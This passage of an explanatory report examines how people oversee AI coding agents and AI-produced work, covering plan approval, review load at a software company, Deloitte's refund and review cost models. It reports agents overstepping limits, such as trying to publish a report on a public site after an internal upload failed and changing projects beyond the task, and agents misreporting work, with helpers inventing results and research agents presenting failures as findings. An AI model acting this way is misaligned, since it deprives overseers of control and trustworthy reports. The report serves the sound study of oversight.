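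Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The next most common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Claude sorted the cases into these groups, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited how far people could check its sorting. Interrupting is a good way to correct a misunderstanding that develops over several minutes, but it is a poor defence against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone has read it.

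Other developers also describe a drift towards less oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, but 40 per cent let it run with little monitoring, and 32 per cent pay less attention once it has proved reliable. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said he wouldn't read anything.

Developers are also supervising more agents at once. A software engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at a time in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. One session he left running at 10 p.m. had three finished pieces of code ready for review the next morning. He could not have watched the agent all night, so his supervision consists of the limits he set beforehand and his review of the completed code.

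Vorwerck wrote these profiles for Anthropic, which chose the customers, so they don't show how often auto mode goes wrong. They are more useful for learning what enthusiastic users still refuse to delegate. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's code. A manager at the health company Garner has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer handles live infrastructure himself. These actions are all hard to undo, and each affects someone besides the developer. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

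### Asking about the plan

Before a large task, Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary language and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

Developers can judge a plan more easily than a command. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the developer would use, whereas a prompt to approve a command shows one technical step whose purpose may be unclear. The developer usually has only one plan to read, and sees it before the work begins, while still thinking about the task. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because nothing has been built yet and the agent can revise the plan.

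The 39 per cent is a rejection rate, and it does not show that people are 13 times as attentive to plans. A plan contains much more that a developer might dislike. They may reject one because it uses the wrong library or does more than they asked, while most single commands give no reason to object. Nobody has published a catch rate for plans, but it would be straightforward to measure by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as the researchers planted dangerous commands, and counting how many people notice it.

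Even so, the difference suggests that a person is most useful where they know something the software does not, which is usually what they want. This is also where the automated check is weakest. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its check had let through, it found that in most cases the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. If the agent had first shown the user a plan that included "overwrite the shared history", the user could have said whether they wanted that. The check could then have compared each command with what the user had approved.

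Approving a plan can't replace control over individual actions, because agents improvise when something fails. In one example at Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A check blocked this step, which no plan would have listed. Agents can also do too much without breaking any rule. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

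Setting rules in advance helps only if people use them to make decisions. In a third version of Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules before the day began for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about every action from the start. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan added participants to the third one after random assignment had ended and asked them only about actions their own rules had left open. Still, the rules gave less protection than hoped. A plan for a particular task may work better than a general rule about deletion, because the user can picture what will happen.

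A refusal raises a similar problem. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. Agents are supposed to look for another route after a refusal, and often that is what the user wants. But a user who clicks "deny" can't show whether they mean "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

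## Reviewers of finished work by AI: code, reports and research

A developer who leaves a coding agent running overnight must decide in the morning whether the finished code as a whole is good enough to use, rather than answer repeated approval prompts. Consultants who let a language model draft part of a report and scientists who let an agent analyse their data face the same decision.

Reviewing finished work is in some ways easier than approving single actions. The reviewer can take an hour or a day, run the code, look up the sources and ask a colleague. The fallback state is usually harmless, since the code or report just goes unused until someone reviews it. But the reviewer did not do the work. People who write an analysis themselves know where each number came from and which steps they were unsure about. In a finished product, a guess can look just like a careful calculation, so the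 reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning or trust it.

A complete log of the agent's steps is of limited help to a reviewer. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two American cities, both birthplaces of presidents, that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than working out the answer from a list of birthplaces. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is no substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

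### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. A colleague normally reviews it before the author merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

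Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. AI doesn't explain the whole rise. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle on average, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

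| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing after the rise, even though the share of pull requests with a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were about 310 after it. The number with a human comment went from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed went from 11 to about 99.

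The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. With twice the load and longer changes to read, many reviewers were probably reading less closely. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the faults.

Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout because they had to wait for an answer. This software company avoided a similar backlog by letting some changes go ahead without waiting for review. Among pull requests that a human reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to the end in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the rise. Overall times improved only because fewer changes went through that kind of review.

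### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's simplest measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change (a *revert*) fell slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers opened more bug fixes, but the number of new features they opened rose by about the same amount.

He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because if lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product, someone would have had to undo them.

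The merge rate shows very little by itself, since a lenient reviewer also merges bad code. The revert rate is better, but it includes an error only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. It misses security holes that nobody has exploited yet, and code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. It can also fall while the number of reverts rises, if the number of pull requests grows faster. At the usage level of April 2026, reverts per developer were up by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8.

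The rates would also have stayed stable if human reviewers had never caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, or if the AI reviewers were now catching those errors well. To find out, the company could ask experienced engineers to carefully review a random sample of the merged changes that no human had read.

Public code shows a similar link between volume and missing review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it, and that how much one person submits may matter more than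 whether AI wrote it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

Familiarity with the code doesn't seem to offer much protection either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Changes from people who had contributed little to a project got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

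### Agents that need help along the way

Many agents still need a person to step in before their work is ready for review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention.

The figure shows how often people stepped in, but not how often the agent would have failed without them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about delegating a day's work and checking it only at the end, because a success rate that includes human steering overstates what an agent will deliver alone. The person who steers also learns how the work was done, which makes the final review easier.

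By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work, such as watching an experiment for crashes, may need no review, but the researchers can't retrace all of it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that worked with very little human help. The research questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were submissions to the conference.

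The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small or hand-picked data, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried several ways to detect a change in a model's data, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

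These graders were unusually well prepared. They had spent months on the same questions and could tell which experiments were missing. This kind of grading takes an expert days, but an ordinary conference reviewer has a few hours and may not know the subject well. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If agents do more of the research, fewer people will have the experience that made these graders effective. Bainbridge made the same argument about the successors of the first plant operators.

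AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, but they listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An experienced person is therefore still useful for deciding which criticisms justify rejecting the paper. The AI reviewers may not have recognised quality at all, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

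Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, but newer models may do better.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

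In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the department's rules and software for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

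Chris Rudge, an outsider who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors and alerted the media. In an email released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a deputy secretary passed on a journalist's questions and asked Deloitte to respond the same day. Deloitte later refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

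In September, Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that its staff had used AI for two small jobs just before issuing the report. They had a model shorten a summary of a court case, and they gave it the complete list of sources so it could put the citations into the right style. Their training had stressed checking all outputs against the source material. Their review of the model's work "corrected some errors" but missed others.

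Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologised to the employment department and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". According to the September letter, a review missed the errors, but according to the apology, the firm didn't follow its own procedures. Both can be true if, for example, staff checked the format of the references without opening the sources. Better training does little to prevent errors by people who already know what to check but don't check it.

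These errors were easy to find, since a search for the cited titles would have shown that some didn't exist. Perhaps the reviewers didn't search because formatting a reference list looked like clerical work, and a person doing that work doesn't usually invent books. If Deloitte's account is right, a simple program could have compared the formatted list with the one staff had supplied and flagged every new title.

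The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report with a corrected version in October 2025 and replaced that version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The review gives no details of the later corrections, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

### A right answer by the wrong method

A reviewer can discover an invented citation by checking the text, but Passi and Singh describe an error that was invisible in the finished product. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

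The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the limits the scientists had set for a correct answer. When they checked its method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies move at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 6, and so is the speed of the middle fly. If the next five move at 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11, the average is still 6, but the middle fly's speed is 4. A reviewer who checked only the first result would have approved a method that uses the middle speed as the average, even though it gives the wrong answer for the second group.

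Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of agents has four requirements:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the steps and assumptions behind the output.
- Control: the person can limit the agent's tools and data and rule out unacceptable methods.
- Timely intervention: the person can stop, redirect or undo the work before errors compound.

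They argue that agent developers focus on intervention because a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. Deloitte's reviewers, for example, had control over the text, time to correct it before publication, and at least some training in what AI gets wrong. But they probably couldn't observe what the model had done, because a neatly formatted list doesn't show which entries the model has changed.

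The fieldwork shows what kinds of errors a reviewer can miss, but not how common they are. It also didn't test whether reviewers who have all four things catch more errors. The list is best used to find out which of the four a particular reviewer lacks.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose a task takes a person 4 hours and AI gets it right 80 per cent of the time. The reviewer never rejects a right answer, and correctly redoes the task by hand whenever they catch an error. If *r* is the review time in hours, *e* the share of outputs with errors and *c* the share of those the reviewer catches, the average time per task is *r* + *e* × *c* × 4 hours. The share of outputs that still contain errors after review is *e* × (1 − *c*).

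| | Average time per task | Outputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 hours | 20% |
| Half-hour review that catches 60% | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.98 hours | 8% |
| 1.5-hour review that catches 90% | 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.22 hours | 2% |
| Person does the task | 4 hours | The person's own error rate |

Both reviews take less time than doing the work by hand. The choice between them depends on how much damage a missed error does. Over 100 tasks, the short review takes 98 hours and stops 12 errors, or about 8 hours per error. The long review takes 124 hours more and stops 6 more errors, or about 21 hours for each additional error.

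If each error wastes less than about 8 hours of work, checking takes more time than it saves. The short review is best between 8 and 21 hours, and the long one above that. Doing all 100 tasks by hand takes another 178 hours and removes at most 2 more errors, so it makes sense only if each error wastes over 89 hours and the person makes practically none. At a hypothetical rate of A$200 an hour, Deloitte's refund alone would have paid for about 485 hours of checking.

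As AI improves, the reviewer reads more correct work for each error found, so checking pays only when errors are more costly:

| Outputs that are right | Short review pays if an error costs more than | Long review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 21 hours |
| 90% | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| 95% | 21 hours | 71 hours |
| 98% | 46 hours | 171 hours |

The table is based on the assumption that reviewers catch the same share of errors however rare errors become. The students who classified blood cells missed a larger share of the cancerous ones when these were rarer, so the true thresholds for accurate systems are probably higher. False overrides also raise the thresholds. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the right answers from a system with 80 per cent accuracy would spend another 0.16 hours per task redoing good work. On the other hand, many errors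 can be fixed in minutes without a complete redo, which reduces the total time needed for checking and correction.

Checking can also take too long to be worthwhile. With a 90 per cent catch rate and 80 per cent accuracy, a review of more than about 3.3 hours takes more time than doing the task by hand. This can happen when the reviewer practically has to repeat an analysis.

By the same figures, a target like the software company's can weaken review. In a 40-hour week, a person can complete 10 tasks by hand, 18 with the long review or about 41 with the short one. The long review falls just short of doubling the output. Someone who uses only the short review easily meets the target, but lets through about nine times as many errors per week as with the long one.

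### Ways to catch more errors

Automated tests are the obvious place to start, because they can easily run on every output. If tests remove half the errors before a person looks, the reviewer moves from the first row of the table to the second. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues provides some evidence for them. In five known cases, an agent's helpers invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to double-check. But a test catches only the kinds of errors its author thought of. The fruit-fly answer passed a test, but would probably have failed if the scientists had run the same analysis on several groups of flies.

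Reviewing a random sample of finished work is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it prevents few errors. A company that reviews a random tenth of its output and catches 90 per cent of the errors in it stops only 9 per cent of all errors. If it finds 4 faulty reports in a random sample of 50, the true rate is probably between 3 and 19 per cent. Choosing what to review by risk can prevent more errors. The best evidence for this comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, where software sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. A company would first have to show that it can predict which reports or code changes are risky.

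Planting errors in work tests the reviewer rather than the system. Anthropic did this and found that its testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. A firm could similarly plant a false citation or a wrong formula, as long as it removes the error before publication. Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching simulated baggage X-rays for rare weapons missed fewer of them after short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback. Searching an image is quite different from following an argument, so the benefit may be smaller for reports.

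A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose a second person spends half an hour reviewing each output the first one passed. If the second reviewer catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors, the average time rises to 1.61 hours and 3.2 per cent of outputs still contain errors. Stopping each extra error then takes about 13 hours, compared with 21 for the long review. If both reviewers mostly overlook the same errors and the second catches only 30 per cent of what remains, it takes about 22 hours, and one careful reviewer is the better choice. Independent double reading has worked well in breast screening. At NeurIPS, the two committees often disagreed, but their disagreements don't show which was right.

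Limits on volume protect the time that all other human checks depend on. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed hundreds of programs and found that programmers who reviewed their own code more slowly removed a larger share of the defects. A pace of 200 lines an hour or less worked well. At that pace, a typical pull request at the software company takes about 18 minutes to review, compared with about 10 before the rise, and each reviewer has twice as many. The study is indirect evidence for limits, because the programmers were checking their own work and nobody capped their output.

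He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan production. Companies would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. A company that measures only merged pull requests cannot tell when its reviewers run out of time.
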